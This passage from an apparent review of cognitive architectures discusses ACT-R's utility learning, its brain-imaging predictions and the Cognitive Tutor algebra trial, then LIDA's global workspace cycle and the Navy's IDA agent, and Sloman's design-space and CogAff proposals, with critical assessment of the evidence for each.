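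An experiment by Pirolli and Anderson (1985) shows the effects of both practice and context. Participants learned sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" and practised recognising them for 10 days. Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. With M at 1.5 and attention divided among three words, the equations imply that retrieval takes about twice as long when both the person and the place appear in three sentences instead of one. They also imply that four times as much practice halves the retrieval time. Anderson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and actual recognition times. They estimated the latency factor (890 milliseconds) and the time for reading the sentence and responding (597 milliseconds) from the data, but these values only stretch and shift the predicted curve, which doesn't change the correlation. The experiment was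 almost twenty years old when they made this comparison, so they were fitting the model to known results.

### How rules compete and combine

When several rules match the buffers, ACT-R selects the one with the highest utility, a number it learns from experience. *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the ACT-R tutorial, describes the current method, in which a reward changes the utility of all the rules that led up to it:

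new utility = old utility + α × (R − old utility)

The learning rate, α, is 0.2 by default. R is the reward minus the number of seconds between the rule's selection and the reward, so rules that fired earlier receive less credit. Suppose a rule starts with a utility of 0 and fires 2 seconds before a reward of 10. R is 8, and the utility rises to 1.6. If this happens again, the utility rises to 2.88, and with enough repetitions it approaches 8.

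The tutorial applies this to a puzzle in which people make a stick of a given length, either by adding to a short stick or by cutting pieces off a long one. Each strategy has its own rules, and the one that succeeds more often gains utility.

ACT-R also adds noise to utilities, so it sometimes tries a rule that looks worse. The probability of choosing rule i is:

probability of i = e^(Uᵢ/k) / (e^(U₁/k) + e^(U₂/k) + …)

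U₁, U₂ and so on are the utilities of the matching rules, and k sets the amount of noise. When k is 0.5, a rule with a utility of 2 is chosen over a rule with a utility of 1 about 88% of the time.

This noise helps explain people's well-known tendency to choose each option about as often as it succeeds, even though always choosing the most successful one would work better. In a 1964 experiment, people had to guess which of two buttons would light up, and one did so 90% of the time. An ACT-R model of the experiment would eventually choose that button 86% of the time, which makes it right on about 79% of trials, compared with 90% for choosing it every time. The model used an older formula for utility, the chance of success multiplied by the value of the goal, minus the time needed to achieve it. ACT-R's developers have since replaced that formula, and according to a university course page,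 *Introduction to ACT-R*, there is "no strong theory or evidence for any particular RL system" (RL is reinforcement learning).

ACT-R can also create rules by merging two that fire in succession. Suppose a participant has memorised pairs of words and numbers, including "vanilla" with 7. At first, one rule retrieves the number that goes with the word on the screen, and another types it. The merged rule is "if the word is vanilla, type 7", which skips the retrieval. Like Soar's chunking, this turns slow deliberation into a quick response. But Soar can use a new rule immediately, whereas in the 2004 version of ACT-R a new rule starts with no chance of being selected. That chance grows a little each time the same two rules fire in succession, so skill develops gradually, as it does in people.

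### Predictions made before a brain scan

Publishing or fixing a model's predictions before running an experiment is a harder test than fitting old data. *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* (Borst, Taatgen and colleagues, 2010) did this for multitasking. Participants alternated between subtracting two ten-digit numbers, one column at a time, and typing ten letters. Easy subtraction needed no borrowing, while hard subtraction needed it in six columns. The easy typing task showed each letter on the screen, while the hard one showed a whole word that vanished once participants had typed the first letter. On half of the trials, participants also listened to a short story and answered a question about it.

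Both hard versions require people to remember something between turns, either whether they are borrowing or which letter comes next. ACT-R's module for intermediate results can hold only one such item. When both tasks are hard, the model has to retrieve the old item and swap it back in at every step, so the combination should be harder than the two difficulties added together. The model had already matched response times and accuracy in earlier experiments. Borst and colleagues then used it to predict the results of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Earlier ACT-R studies had linked each module to a small region of the brain. The longer the model uses a module, the more activity it predicts in that module's region.

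The researchers left the settings for the blood response at ACT-R's default values and then scanned 13 students. They had to discard the data from three, including one who fell asleep in the scanner.

| Brain region and module | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intraparietal sulcus (intermediate results) | No activity from two easy tasks; a disproportionate rise when both are hard | Activity even with two easy tasks; a disproportionate rise only when participants also heard a story |
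| Part of the prefrontal cortex (memory for facts) | A disproportionate rise when both tasks are hard | No disproportionate rise, though harder tasks generally increased activity |
| Motor cortex (hand movements) | Lower but longer activity in harder conditions, with the same total | As predicted |
| Fusiform gyrus (vision) | More activity with hard subtraction, slightly less with hard typing | More activity with hard subtraction; no decrease with hard typing |
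| Auditory cortex (hearing) | Activity only during stories, slightly less when the other tasks are hard | Activity only during stories; the decrease was not statistically significant |

The motor result is the most persuasive, because the model predicted a lower peak in the harder task, where most people would expect higher activity everywhere. It predicted this since participants made the same number of clicks over a longer time. The evidence for the main hypothesis is weaker. The disproportionate rise in the intraparietal sulcus was barely significant with the story (p = 0.049) and did not appear without it.

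Borst and colleagues suggested that the predicted effect in the prefrontal cortex did not appear because people might retrieve a recently used item too quickly for the scanner to detect. They wrote that the effect "was not an inevitable prediction" of their model, and that its absence did not undermine their framework. Fast retrieval is a plausible explanation, since the behavioural data had never separated the time for retrieval from the time for swapping. But this explanation also means that a prediction can fail without any consequence for ACT-R itself. *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition* treats a later multitasking study more constructively, using mismatches between predicted and measured activity to locate problems in the model.

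### An algebra course based on the theory

Anderson's theory has also been used in schools. A cognitive tutor is a program that represents a school subject as production rules. Whitehill's example is a rule for proving that two triangles are similar by showing that two pairs of angles are equal. The tutor compares a student's steps with its rules, gives hints, and estimates which rules the student has learned so that it can choose suitable problems. Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, sold by Carnegie Learning, combines a cognitive tutor with a textbook and ordinary lessons.

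In 2007 the US Department of Education funded RAND, a research institute, to test the course in a randomised trial. Carnegie Learning's *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* (2023) reports that the trial included 147 middle and high schools in seven states, with more than 19,000 students. Some schools adopted the course for two years while others kept their existing algebra teaching. The researchers found no benefit in the first year. In the second, high-school students on the course did significantly better in algebra. The estimated gain in middle schools was similar but not statistically significant. The Christensen Institute, a think tank, estimates that the improvement would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The US government's What Works Clearinghouse, in its review of *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), found that the trial met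 its standards "without reservations".

It is much less clear how much of this gain is due to ACT-R. The trial compared a whole course with whatever schools were doing before, so the benefit could have come from the textbook, the lessons or the software. The course was based on the same theory and rules in the first year, when it had no measurable effect, which suggests that teachers' experience with it mattered. Students were also meant to master one topic before starting the next, a principle fundamental to this kind of tutoring. But Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, examined the software's logs from the trial and found that students frequently left a section without having shown that they had mastered it. A later project, described in the research grant database Grantome, was designed to look for the mechanisms behind the course's effect in the same logs.

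The tutor also depends on only part of the theory, the claim that skills break down into separate rules that students can learn one at a time. The equations for memory and timing could be wrong without making the lessons any worse. To measure ACT-R's contribution, researchers would need to compare the course with an otherwise identical one whose software did not use production rules. The trial shows that the theory helped to inspire a useful course, but its share of the eight points is unknown and could be small.

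### The problem of fitting almost anything

ACT-R's reputation in psychology rests largely on how closely its models fit human data. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argue that such fits are poor evidence for any theory with free parameters, which are numbers researchers can adjust to match their results. A good fit does not show which results the theory could not have fitted. If a model could fit the data whether practice made people faster or slower, then fitting the fact that they get faster is no evidence for it. Readers also need to know how variable the data are and whether other results were ever likely. Roberts and Pashler could find no theory in psychology that had been supported mainly by good fits and had led to demonstrable progress. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, similarly argues that only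 a test a theory might plausibly have failed can strongly support it.

Modellers who use a cognitive architecture have a second kind of freedom, because they write the rules. Ludwig (2005), in *Psychologically Inspired Symbolic Cognitive Architectures*, points out that an architecture must specify many details that experiments have not settled, so most of the evidence for it comes from the models people build with it. There is usually more than one way to model a task, and a modeller can keep trying until one works.

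Taatgen and Anderson admit that this freedom is "almost infinite", and one of their examples shows the danger. In the Sugar Factory task, people decide each day how many workers to employ to reach a production target. One ACT-R model used just two rules, which made an initial guess and then looked for similar past experiences. A rival ACT-R model used five competing strategies. Taatgen and Anderson prefer the first because it is simpler. But the rival's builders produced new data that the simple model could not explain until its supporters modified it. ACT-R had supported two different accounts of how people learn the task, and no result so far had counted against the architecture.

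Fixing the parameters in advance is a partial answer. Decay is 0.5 across a wide range of models, and the noise in activation is usually close to 0.4. The threshold and the latency factor vary much more, but Anderson and colleagues report a relationship between them, F = 0.35 × e^τ, so modellers can freely choose only one of the two. The settings in the door-code example don't fit this relationship. A latency factor of 0.5 requires a threshold of about 0.36, not −1, and with that threshold someone who used the code 10 and 100 seconds ago would recall it only about 4% of the time.

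In practice, the parameter settings are less fixed than this suggests. Velde (2022), in *Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model*, reports that researchers tend to search through many parameter values to capture differences between people or changes over time, which is slow and statistically inefficient. Velde also interprets the latency factor as a measure of how cautious a person is before responding. If that is right, it cannot have one correct value for everyone, and researchers need a separate way to measure it. Whitehill, writing as an outsider, reports that ACT-R's definition is spread across many books and articles, and that parts of it change from one to another without explanation. One book gives two conflicting definitions of activation. Such changes make it hard to work out what the theory rules out.

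A more ambitious reply is to have the model learn its own rules instead of having the modeller write them. Anderson and colleagues tested this with a simulated naval radar task, in which people had to identify up to 32 aircraft in six minutes. Sixteen participants improved from about 12 identifications in their first session to about 30 in their twentieth. The ACT-R model received the same instructions as the participants. It began by looking up each step in memory, and gradually merged these steps into fast rules. The model's time between the last two keystrokes fell from 1.7 seconds to 0.3, and its overall improvement was close to the human average. The researchers estimated only two parameters from the data.

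This greatly reduces the freedom to invent rules, but some remains. The researchers translated the instructions into a stilted form of English that the model could process, and assumed that the model never forgot them. About half of the participants' eye movements were to places with no useful information. The model never looked at those places, so the researchers used only the other half to compare where people and the model looked.

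Predicting results in advance is the most direct answer to Roberts and Pashler, since nobody can adjust a model to fit results that do not exist yet. The brain-imaging study did this. Taatgen and Anderson describe another case, a model of pilots programming an airliner's flight computer. Its builders based it on one experiment and then used it to predict a second, in which some problems were already half finished or contained errors. The model solved the new problems and accurately predicted people's times and error rates. Such predictions are still uncommon, and Taatgen and Anderson accept that predicting the results of experiments in general is beyond the current state of the art.

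Anderson and Christian Lebiere took a different approach in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* (2003). They argued that researchers should judge a theory by its breadth as well as its fit to particular experiments, and condensed Newell's requirements for a human mind into twelve criteria:

- flexible behaviour
- real-time performance
- adaptive behaviour
- a vast knowledge base
- dynamic behaviour, meaning the ability to cope with a changing and unpredictable world
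- the integration of knowledge
- natural language
- learning
- development
- evolution
- self-awareness
- realisation in the brain

They then graded ACT-R and classical connectionism, an approach based on neural networks. They said ACT-R's strengths came from combining rules with numerical quantities such as activation, and its weaknesses were mostly in areas its researchers had not yet studied intensively.

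The test discourages researchers from perfecting a theory of one small task. Anderson and Lebiere, to their credit, published their own theory's weak points. But the grades are their own judgements, and the test does not measure what a theory rules out. An architecture could score well on many criteria by using a different set of hand-written rules for each. Having to meet many criteria restricts a theory only if the same mechanisms and settings must work for all of them.

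The objection that a good fit may owe more to the modeller's choices than to the architecture is now much weaker for ACT-R's account of memory, where one equation with one decay rate has worked for recognising sentences, remembering lists and learning categories. It remains strong for models of complex tasks, where the modeller chooses the strategy. The few predictions made in advance are better evidence for ACT-R than the many fits, even though some of those predictions failed.

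### Checking the logic of a model

The rules of an ACT-R model are readable, so researchers can look for errors in its logic before they compare it with human behaviour. Centaur, a rival to ACT-R, is a language model trained to predict human choices and has no such list of rules to inspect. Running a model a few hundred times may not reveal a rare fault. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to establish whether a program has some property, such as always stopping, in every situation it could reach.

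Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, took some early steps towards this for both ACT-R and Soar. They built three small models in each architecture and rewrote them for nuXmv, a program that checks such properties automatically. They were guided by the Common Model of Cognition, a proposed summary of what the main architectures share. In the simplest model, an agent eats if it is hungry, drinks if it is thirsty, and stops when it is neither. If it is both, it eats first. This model has only four starting states, so a reader can confirm that it always stops.

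The answer is less obvious for the second model, which solves a water-jug puzzle. The ACT-R version avoids repeating its previous states and resets when it runs out of moves, but it does not evaluate a move's long-term consequences. Ganeriwala and colleagues warn that it may enter loops. An automatic check could show whether it does, and from which state.

They did not run any automatic checks, however. They translated the models by hand, which they found tedious and prone to error, and left out ACT-R's random retrieval and utility learning as well as Soar's chunking. These omissions matter most for the third model, based on the experiment with the hippie in the park, which is meant to show that people take longer to recognise a sentence when they know more facts about the person or place. In ACT-R that delay comes from activation, which the translation omits. A checker could confirm that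 the simplified model always gives an answer, but not that it takes longer when there are more facts.

Ganeriwala and colleagues describe 2019 work by Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, who took automatic checking further by translating ACT-R models into timed automata. These are mathematical descriptions of machines whose steps take specified amounts of time. The researchers could then search automatically for deadlocks and incorrectly written rules, and test whether a model could meet its timing requirements. Such checks can establish that a program correctly implements a psychologist's theory of a task, but only experiments can show whether people do the task that way.

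## LIDA: competition for attention in a repeating cycle

Soar and ACT-R both consider many possibilities at once and then narrow them to a single operator or rule. LIDA adds an earlier narrowing step, in which small processes compete over which piece of information the rest of the system will receive before it chooses an action. Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, and his colleagues developed LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) from IDA, an earlier program they built for the US Navy.

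### Global workspace theory

The idea for this bottleneck comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in a 1988 book. In this theory, the mind consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel, almost always unconsciously, and exchange little information. Coalitions of these processes compete for a small, short-lived store, the global workspace. The winning coalition's content becomes conscious and, as Baars and Franklin (2003) explain, then goes out to many of the unconscious specialists. Baars compares the mind to a theatre in which an audience of experts sits in the dark, watching one bright spot on the stage. When something unfamiliar happens, all the experts learn of it and the relevant ones respond, so nobody has to know in advance which of them can help. Newell's picture of workers around a blackboard is similar, except that his workers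 could see the whole board.

Franklin's group uses "conscious" in a purely functional sense, to mean that the system has broadcast some content. The group does not claim that LIDA has experiences.

### One cycle, step by step

Franklin, Madl and colleagues, in *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (2016), define a mind as the control structure of an agent that must keep answering the question "What do I do next?" They intend it to cover people, animals and machines. Suppose a thirsty person sits at a table with a glass of water on it while a radio plays quietly.

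The cycle begins with perception. Simple detectors respond to features such as shape and colour, and activate nodes in a recognition memory. This is a network whose nodes represent objects, categories, events and feelings, so it has a node for thirst as well as one for the glass. When a node's activation passes a threshold, a copy of it enters working memory. (LIDA's builders call this store the Workspace, which is separate from the Global Workspace.)

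Each item that enters working memory automatically cues the long-term memories, which return whatever they associate with it. The glass might bring back the memory of filling it an hour ago, and that memory can cue others. LIDA's builders call these results local associations. Codelets, small programs that each detect one kind of situation, then add links. One might link the glass to the action of grasping, and another might record an event from two seconds earlier as the cause of a noise.

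Working memory now contains far more than the agent can deal with, so a second group, the attention codelets, picks out what matters. One might look for sudden noises and another for anything that serves the current goal. When an attention codelet finds a match, it puts the content into a coalition and gives the coalition an activation. The activation depends on how active the content already was, how well it matches what the codelet looks for, and how successful the codelet has been. After a very strong coalition wins, all attention codelets assign less activation for a while.

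The coalition with the highest activation wins. Four events can start the competition: one coalition passes a threshold, the coalitions together pass a collective threshold, no new coalition arrives for some time, or too long goes by without a broadcast. In the example, thirst and the glass probably beat the radio, but a loud crash would beat both.

The broadcast reaches almost every part of the system, including procedural memory, which stores schemes. A scheme consists of a context, an action and an expected result, so it resembles a production rule with a prediction attached. Schemes that fit the broadcast supply candidate actions, such as reaching for the glass, and LIDA selects one. It also creates a codelet that monitors the result, so that if the hand misses the glass, this failure can compete for attention in a later cycle.

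Every broadcast also causes learning in nearly all the memories. LIDA adds new entries whenever it can, strengthens those that come up again and lets the others fade. Soar's chunking is far more selective, because it creates a rule only when a substate produces a result. LIDA first stores events in a memory that lasts between a few hours and a day. This is meant to explain why people remember where they parked this morning but not where they parked two weeks ago. Events that have not faded by the time the agent is offline, as in human sleep, move into long-term memory.

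Franklin and colleagues conclude from this design that people cannot learn anything significant without being conscious of it. This is one of the model's more testable claims, because a clear case of lasting subliminal learning would refute it. They attribute reported cases to priming, a temporary effect of earlier exposure, which they consider too limited and brief to be "significant". But unless they specify beforehand how large or long-lasting an effect has to be, they could dismiss almost any counterexample in the same way.

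### A sailor asks for a new post

IDA used an earlier version of this cycle for office work. In *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (2003), Franklin explains that the Navy employed about 280 people, called detailers, to find sailors a new post at the end of each tour of duty. IDA's task was to replace the detailers who dealt with aircraft technicians.

Suppose a technician sends an email with his name, social security number and pay grade, and asks for a job on the West Coast. IDA could recognise a few dozen types of message. It did so by matching features of the text to templates, without parsing the grammar, so it is debatable whether it understood what it read. It used the name and number to look up the sailor's personnel record, then searched the Navy's list of vacancies for jobs that met the fixed requirements. Each job on this shortlist received a score:

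fitness = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures how well the job does on one issue or policy, such as moving costs or the policy on sea duty after shore duty, and each w is the weight given to it. IDA had to follow about 60 policies. It calculated the score in several steps. Attention codelets brought the values into the global workspace one after another, and other codelets responded by writing the next value into working memory.

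IDA then checked the dates, starting with the highest-scoring job. It chose a departure date for the technician, added time for leave, travel and any training, and calculated when he would arrive. If he would arrive outside the period in which the new post had to be filled, IDA recorded the gap in months. It could try other departure dates, and might drop the job after several failures.

The remaining jobs competed for attention through codelets with different preferences. A codelet that put great weight on low moving costs might propose the second job on the list, even if that job had low priority and a large gap. To make the proposal, the codelet had to win the competition for the global workspace. A timekeeper codelet then started a timer. If no other codelet objected or proposed a different job before it ran out, the timekeeper marked the job as one to offer. Franklin took this procedure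 from the nineteenth-century psychologist William James, who thought that people act on any idea that comes to mind unless it provokes an opposing one. To prevent two codelets from proposing rival jobs forever, a proposal lost activation each time a codelet repeated it, and the timekeeper allowed less and less time.

IDA wrote to the technician with an offer. He could refuse it, request a particular base, or ask to wait for the next list of vacancies. IDA evaluated each request by the same process and replied with its reasons, sometimes suggesting another job. A negotiation might take half a dozen messages. If they could not agree, IDA assigned a post, though the Navy wanted this to be as rare as possible.

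IDA could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders, but as of 2003 it had not handled a real request. Detailers tested it by playing the part of sailors. Two years into the five-year project, the Navy had changed its plan to a system that would give each of more than 300,000 sailors their own agent. Franklin and colleagues report that the Navy tested and accepted IDA, and that a commercial software firm worked on adapting it to the web. Neither account gives the criteria for acceptance or compares IDA's choices with those of detailers.

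The tests also do not show how much the global workspace contributed to the system's success. Kelemen, Franklin and Liang write in *Learning High Quality Decisions with Neural Networks in "Conscious" Software Agents* that the main task of the module that scored the jobs was to provide most of the decision-making. A much simpler program that ranked jobs with the same formula might have made many of the same offers. TacAir-Soar's success likewise does not show how much its architecture contributed.

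Franklin believed that the same technology, given additional knowledge, could do the work of travel agents, bank loan officers and many other people who deal with clients and databases. Programmers would have had to supply that knowledge for each occupation, because they had built IDA entirely by hand and it did not learn. LIDA's learning mechanisms were a response to this limitation.

### How long does a cycle take?

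Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011), in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, estimated the length of a human cycle from other researchers' experiments, most of which recorded electrical activity in the brain or briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses. They concluded that perception takes 80–100 milliseconds, that the broadcast begins 200–280 milliseconds after something appears, and that choosing an action takes another 60–110 milliseconds. A whole cycle therefore takes 260–390 milliseconds. These figures apply to very simple tasks that mostly don't require recalling information. Later publications by the group, including *Embodied Intelligence* (Kronsted, Kugele and colleagues, 2022), use a wider range of 200–500 milliseconds.

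The group also states that people go through about ten cycles a second. This is possible despite the length of each cycle because cycles can overlap, but broadcasts have to happen one at a time. Madl and colleagues link each conscious moment to one wave of the theta rhythm, a pattern of brain activity that repeats four to seven times a second. Each cycle has one broadcast, so if they are right, there can be no more than about seven cycles a second. In the online tutorial *How Minds Work*, Franklin gives a range of five to ten cycles a second, and the lower part of that range is consistent with the theta rhythm.

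### Experiments with LIDA agents

Franklin's group built several LIDA agents to take part in simulated psychology experiments. The simplest had to press a button when a light turned green. Its average reaction time over 30 trials was 283 milliseconds, compared with about 200 for people. Madl and colleagues think people are faster mainly because they prepare the movement while they wait, which LIDA could not do.

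The agent's time was not an independent prediction, because the researchers had based its main settings on human data. For example, they ran its attention codelets every 200 milliseconds because they had concluded that human conscious processing starts at about that point. The task also used very little of the architecture. The agent received the colour of the light directly, without processing an image, and the global workspace only ever held one coalition, so there was no competition.

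A second agent addressed an objection to the theory. LIDA's broadcasts are separate events, which suggests that consciousness consists of a series of frames, like a film. In 1968 the psychologist Alan Allport published an experiment that seemed to rule this out. Participants repeatedly watched a line jump upwards through 12 positions on a screen, then a blank interval of the same length. They adjusted the speed until they saw lines in all 12 positions flickering together, with no movement.

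If consciousness came in strictly separate frames, movement would disappear at two different speeds. At the first, one complete cycle of lines and blank screen would fit into a frame. At the second, twice as fast, frames containing all the lines would alternate with empty ones. Participants who started with a slow line and sped it up would stop at the first speed, while those who started with a fast line and slowed it down would stop at the second. Allport found no such difference. In LIDA, however, important content can persist from one frame into the next, which removes the second stopping point. The table gives the average length of a cycle, in milliseconds, when movement disappeared. The full-screen version had no blank interval.

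| Version and direction of adjustment | People | LIDA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Half screen, speeding up | 95.5 | 96 |
| Half screen, slowing down | 81.4 | 96 |
| Full screen, speeding up | 86.2 | 84 |
| Full screen, slowing down | 70.7 | 84 |

Separate frames would have produced a difference of nearly 50 milliseconds between the first two rows. People's averages differed by 14 milliseconds, which Madl and colleagues say is not statistically significant. The agent shows that a series of separate broadcasts is compatible with Allport's result, which helps answer the objection. But it does not show that human consciousness works this way, since Allport's result also fits the continuous view he preferred. In both versions, people stopped at a shorter cycle when slowing the line down, which the agent did not reproduce.

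Two later agents simulated experiments on attention. In the first experiment, people look for two letters in a rapid stream of digits. They tend to miss the second letter if it comes shortly after the first with a digit in between, an effect called the attentional blink. The agent reproduced this because its builders assumed that noticing a target uses up a limited resource, which takes about 400 milliseconds to recover. A model based on ACT-R also simulates the effect, so the result is not evidence for LIDA over ACT-R. The second agent reported whether a target appeared on the left or the right after a coloured cue. It took 360 milliseconds on average when the cue had appeared on the same side as the target and 380 when it had appeared on the other side, which Franklin and colleagues describe as similar to human performance.

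Roberts and Pashler's criticism of good fits applies to all four results, and Madl and colleagues accept that matching human times with adjusted parameters proves neither their hypothesis nor their estimates. They propose a stricter test: one set of parameters would have to work for many different experiments without readjustment. ACT-R's fixed rate of decay comes closer to passing such a test than anything in LIDA.

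### A broad model and a smaller program

LIDA is both a written description of how minds work and a software framework for building agents. The description is much larger than the framework. In 2011, Madl and colleagues called the framework "almost completely implemented" in one passage and partially implemented in another. Five years later, Franklin and colleagues listed 20 mechanisms and modules. The framework fully implemented seven of them, partially implemented another seven and lacked the other six.

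| State of the framework in 2016 | Mechanisms and modules |
|---|---|
| Complete | Working memory, the record of recent broadcasts, the global workspace, short-term and long-term memory for events, procedural memory, action selection |
| Partial | Sensory memory, recognition memory, structure-building codelets, attention codelets, memory for movements, execution of movements, learning |
| Missing | Spatial memory, connection to a robot, emotions, emergency reactions that bypass the broadcast, deliberate decisions, moral decisions |

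Individual LIDA agents had partial versions of spatial memory, the robot connection and moral decisions, but none had the other three missing items. The lack of deliberate decisions is surprising, since IDA had chosen between jobs through proposals and objections more than a decade earlier.

LIDA's central hypothesis is that cycles are the "atoms" from which planning, reasoning and all other complex thought are built. Most of the group's work on LIDA had dealt with what happens within a single cycle. Medical Agent X, a program for diagnosing patients, was meant to reason over many cycles, but it was still under development in 2016 and depended on medical knowledge that programmers would enter by hand. The experiments therefore tested individual cycles, not whether complex thought can be built from them.

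*How Minds Work* is subtitled *A Cognitive Theory of Everything*, and its abstract states that the IDA model "accurately reflects the full range of cognitive processes" found in nature. In the text, Franklin writes more modestly that he can ask how almost any mental process works in the model and get an answer, but that the answer is a hypothesis that may be wrong. This gives him "at least the illusion that I understand how minds work". *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (Franklin et al., 2005) acknowledges that the model did not predict numerical results from experiments, and describes its hypotheses as testable "in principle".

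LIDA comes close to being a "theory of everything" in the limited sense of offering an account of every mental process. Researchers are far from showing that these accounts are correct, or that a single program can produce all the abilities they describe. The claim of breadth applies to the architecture on paper, while the systems people have built with it perform a handful of narrow tasks and do not demonstrate general intelligence. A broad description can still suggest hypotheses and help researchers check whether ideas about memory, attention and action are compatible. This fits Franklin's wider view that researchers can learn about minds by designing them.

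In *Conceptual Commitments of the LIDA Model of Cognition*, Franklin, Strain and colleagues (2014) argue that work on whole minds "cannot await theoretical convergence" in all of psychology, neuroscience and AI, where researchers still disagree about the basics of perception, memory and attention. Anyone building a complete model, they argue, must adopt tentative hypotheses and connect them into one framework. They call these hypotheses conceptual commitments and invite other researchers to discuss which ones are essential for general artificial intelligence. Laird was among those who responded, with a commentary on the commitments behind Soar.

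This is a good reason to start early, since waiting for agreement could mean never building anything. But tentative hypotheses are useful only if researchers can find out which are wrong. Researchers can't run the parts of LIDA that exist only on paper to see whether they fail.

### The project after Franklin

Franklin died in January 2023. That May, Kugele (2023) completed a doctoral thesis at Memphis, thanking past and present members of the Cognitive Computing Research Group for their contributions to LIDA. The group's online publication list, *Papers*, includes three papers from 2023. Daqi Dong wrote two of them alone, both about enabling an agent to describe its conscious contents to others. Franklin wrote the third with three co-authors, about how LIDA could model the self.

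In March 2026 the list still contained nothing later. It may be out of date, so it does not prove that work on LIDA has stopped. But Franklin was an author of every paper on the list from 2014 to 2022, which suggests that the project depended heavily on him. Some designers of agents built around language models have since adopted the idea of a shared workspace, which does not depend on LIDA's software.

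## Exploring the space of possible designs as a research method

Soar, ACT-R and LIDA each came from years of work on a single design. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, proposed a different kind of research, in which people study many possible designs for minds and compare what each is good for. He set out the idea in a 1984 paper, *The structure of the space of possible minds*, and was still developing it with colleagues in robotics more than twenty years later.

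### Sloman's argument

Sloman starts from the claim that many kinds of mind are possible. Ball (2022), a science writer, quotes the 1984 paper's statement that "there is not just one sort of mind". Sloman also rejected a single major boundary between things with minds and things without, and Mind Matters (2022), a news site, quotes his view that there are many smaller divisions instead. His slides *Can we design a mind* list the minds of human toddlers and teenagers alongside those of bonobos, squirrels, lions, termites and fleas. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, adds extraterrestrials, artificial minds of every kind and animals that could have evolved but never did.

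Sloman's second claim is that each design suits some requirements and not others. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) calls the set of possible designs for behaving systems "design space" and the set of possible requirements "niche space". A niche is everything an agent has to do, together with the limits it has to work within. A newborn deer has to run with the herd soon after birth, so it needs a control system that works almost immediately. A human baby, who may eventually become a physicist, can start out helpless.

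Sloman concludes that no design is best for everything. Animals with very different architectures have survived in different ways. He says the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, covers a tiny part of niche space, since a machine that passed it easily might still be unable to fly an airliner safely or control a robot's movements. He considers it silly to argue about which test of performance is correct, because scientists and engineers with different goals need different tests.

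From these claims Sloman concludes that researchers can understand a single mind only by comparing it with others. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) argues that nobody can expect to understand all the trade-offs in the human design without looking at alternatives. He would prefer a comparison like a good consumer report, which describes how each product performs under various conditions and need not produce a score or ranking. The online essay *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, by luccogzest, takes a similar position on current AI, treating performance as evidence about a system's architecture instead of as a measure of intelligence in itself.

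Few people would dispute that minds vary, or that different tasks call for different designs, but the conclusion goes further. Explaining why a mind has a certain feature does require knowing what would happen without it. For example, ACT-R's buffers hold one item each, and an explanation of that limit would have to show what a mind with larger buffers would gain and lose. But this only requires comparison with a few similar designs, so it doesn't show that psychologists need to know about termites, let alone that anyone needs a map of the whole space.

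Sloman would probably answer by describing the structure he expects the space of designs to have, with sharp breaks as well as smooth regions. Making a system faster is a smooth change, but enabling it to build structures inside other structures, with no fixed limit on depth, is a jump. He calls a series of changes from one design to another a trajectory. A tadpole turns into a frog within one lifetime, but Sloman suspects that nothing in its surroundings could make a frog's egg grow into a giraffe. A change that large would take many generations of evolution or, in a machine, major re-engineering. Niches also change, because each species is part of the environment of others.

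He recommends concentrating on the major breaks and comparing the designs and requirements before and after each one. This would retrace evolution by analysis. Simulating evolution may not work as well, since it can produce an impressive result without anyone learning why the design succeeds. Experimenters had already evolved neural networks that could control robots but seemed impossible to understand, and programs that search for agent designs automatically could have the same problem.

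### CogAff: three layers of control

Sloman sketches the space as a grid called CogAff, after his group's Cognition and Affect project. Its columns are perception, central processing and action. Its rows are three layers of control, which he thinks may have evolved at different times.

The reactive layer responds as soon as its triggering conditions occur, unless another reaction blocks the response. It can do many things at once because each response has its own circuit. But it cannot represent several possible actions and choose between them. Insects may be entirely reactive.

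A deliberative layer helps an agent handle situations for which its reactive layer has no suitable response. It combines actions in new ways and evaluates the combinations in a temporary memory before trying any of them. A plan with K steps and N options at each step has N^K possible versions, so ten steps with five options each give nearly 10 million. Testing them all in the real world would be slow and often dangerous. The deliberative layer can itself become overloaded, because one general-purpose facility has to serve many different tasks. Sloman suggests that people reduce this load by transferring well-practised plans to the reactive layer, as learner drivers do. Soar's chunking and ACT-R's merging of rules are specific mechanisms for doing something similar.

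The third layer, which Sloman calls meta-management, monitors and controls deliberation. It might detect that the agent is spending too long on an unsolvable problem, that one goal is interfering with another, or that a quicker method is available. A driver in an unfamiliar town could be using all three layers, braking when a child runs out, planning a route to the station, and realising after passing the same church three times that the plan isn't working.

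Sloman argues that meta-management can monitor itself, so this arrangement does not need a fourth layer to watch the third, a fifth to watch the fourth, and so on. But it cannot monitor everything. He compares it to the senior managers of a large organisation, who receive simplified and sometimes misleading reports. An agent's knowledge of its own thinking may therefore be wrong.

CogAff is a schema that designers can fill in differently. A design for an insect might use only the reactive layer. H-CogAff, Sloman's version for humans, has all three layers and an alarm system. The alarms recognise emergencies quickly and can redirect the rest of the mind, for instance to make the agent freeze or flee. Because they have to be fast, they rely on crude pattern recognition and sometimes go off when there is no emergency. Sloman uses them to explain certain short-lived emotions. The layers also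 allow for lasting states such as grief, which can lie dormant and then take over a person's attention again.

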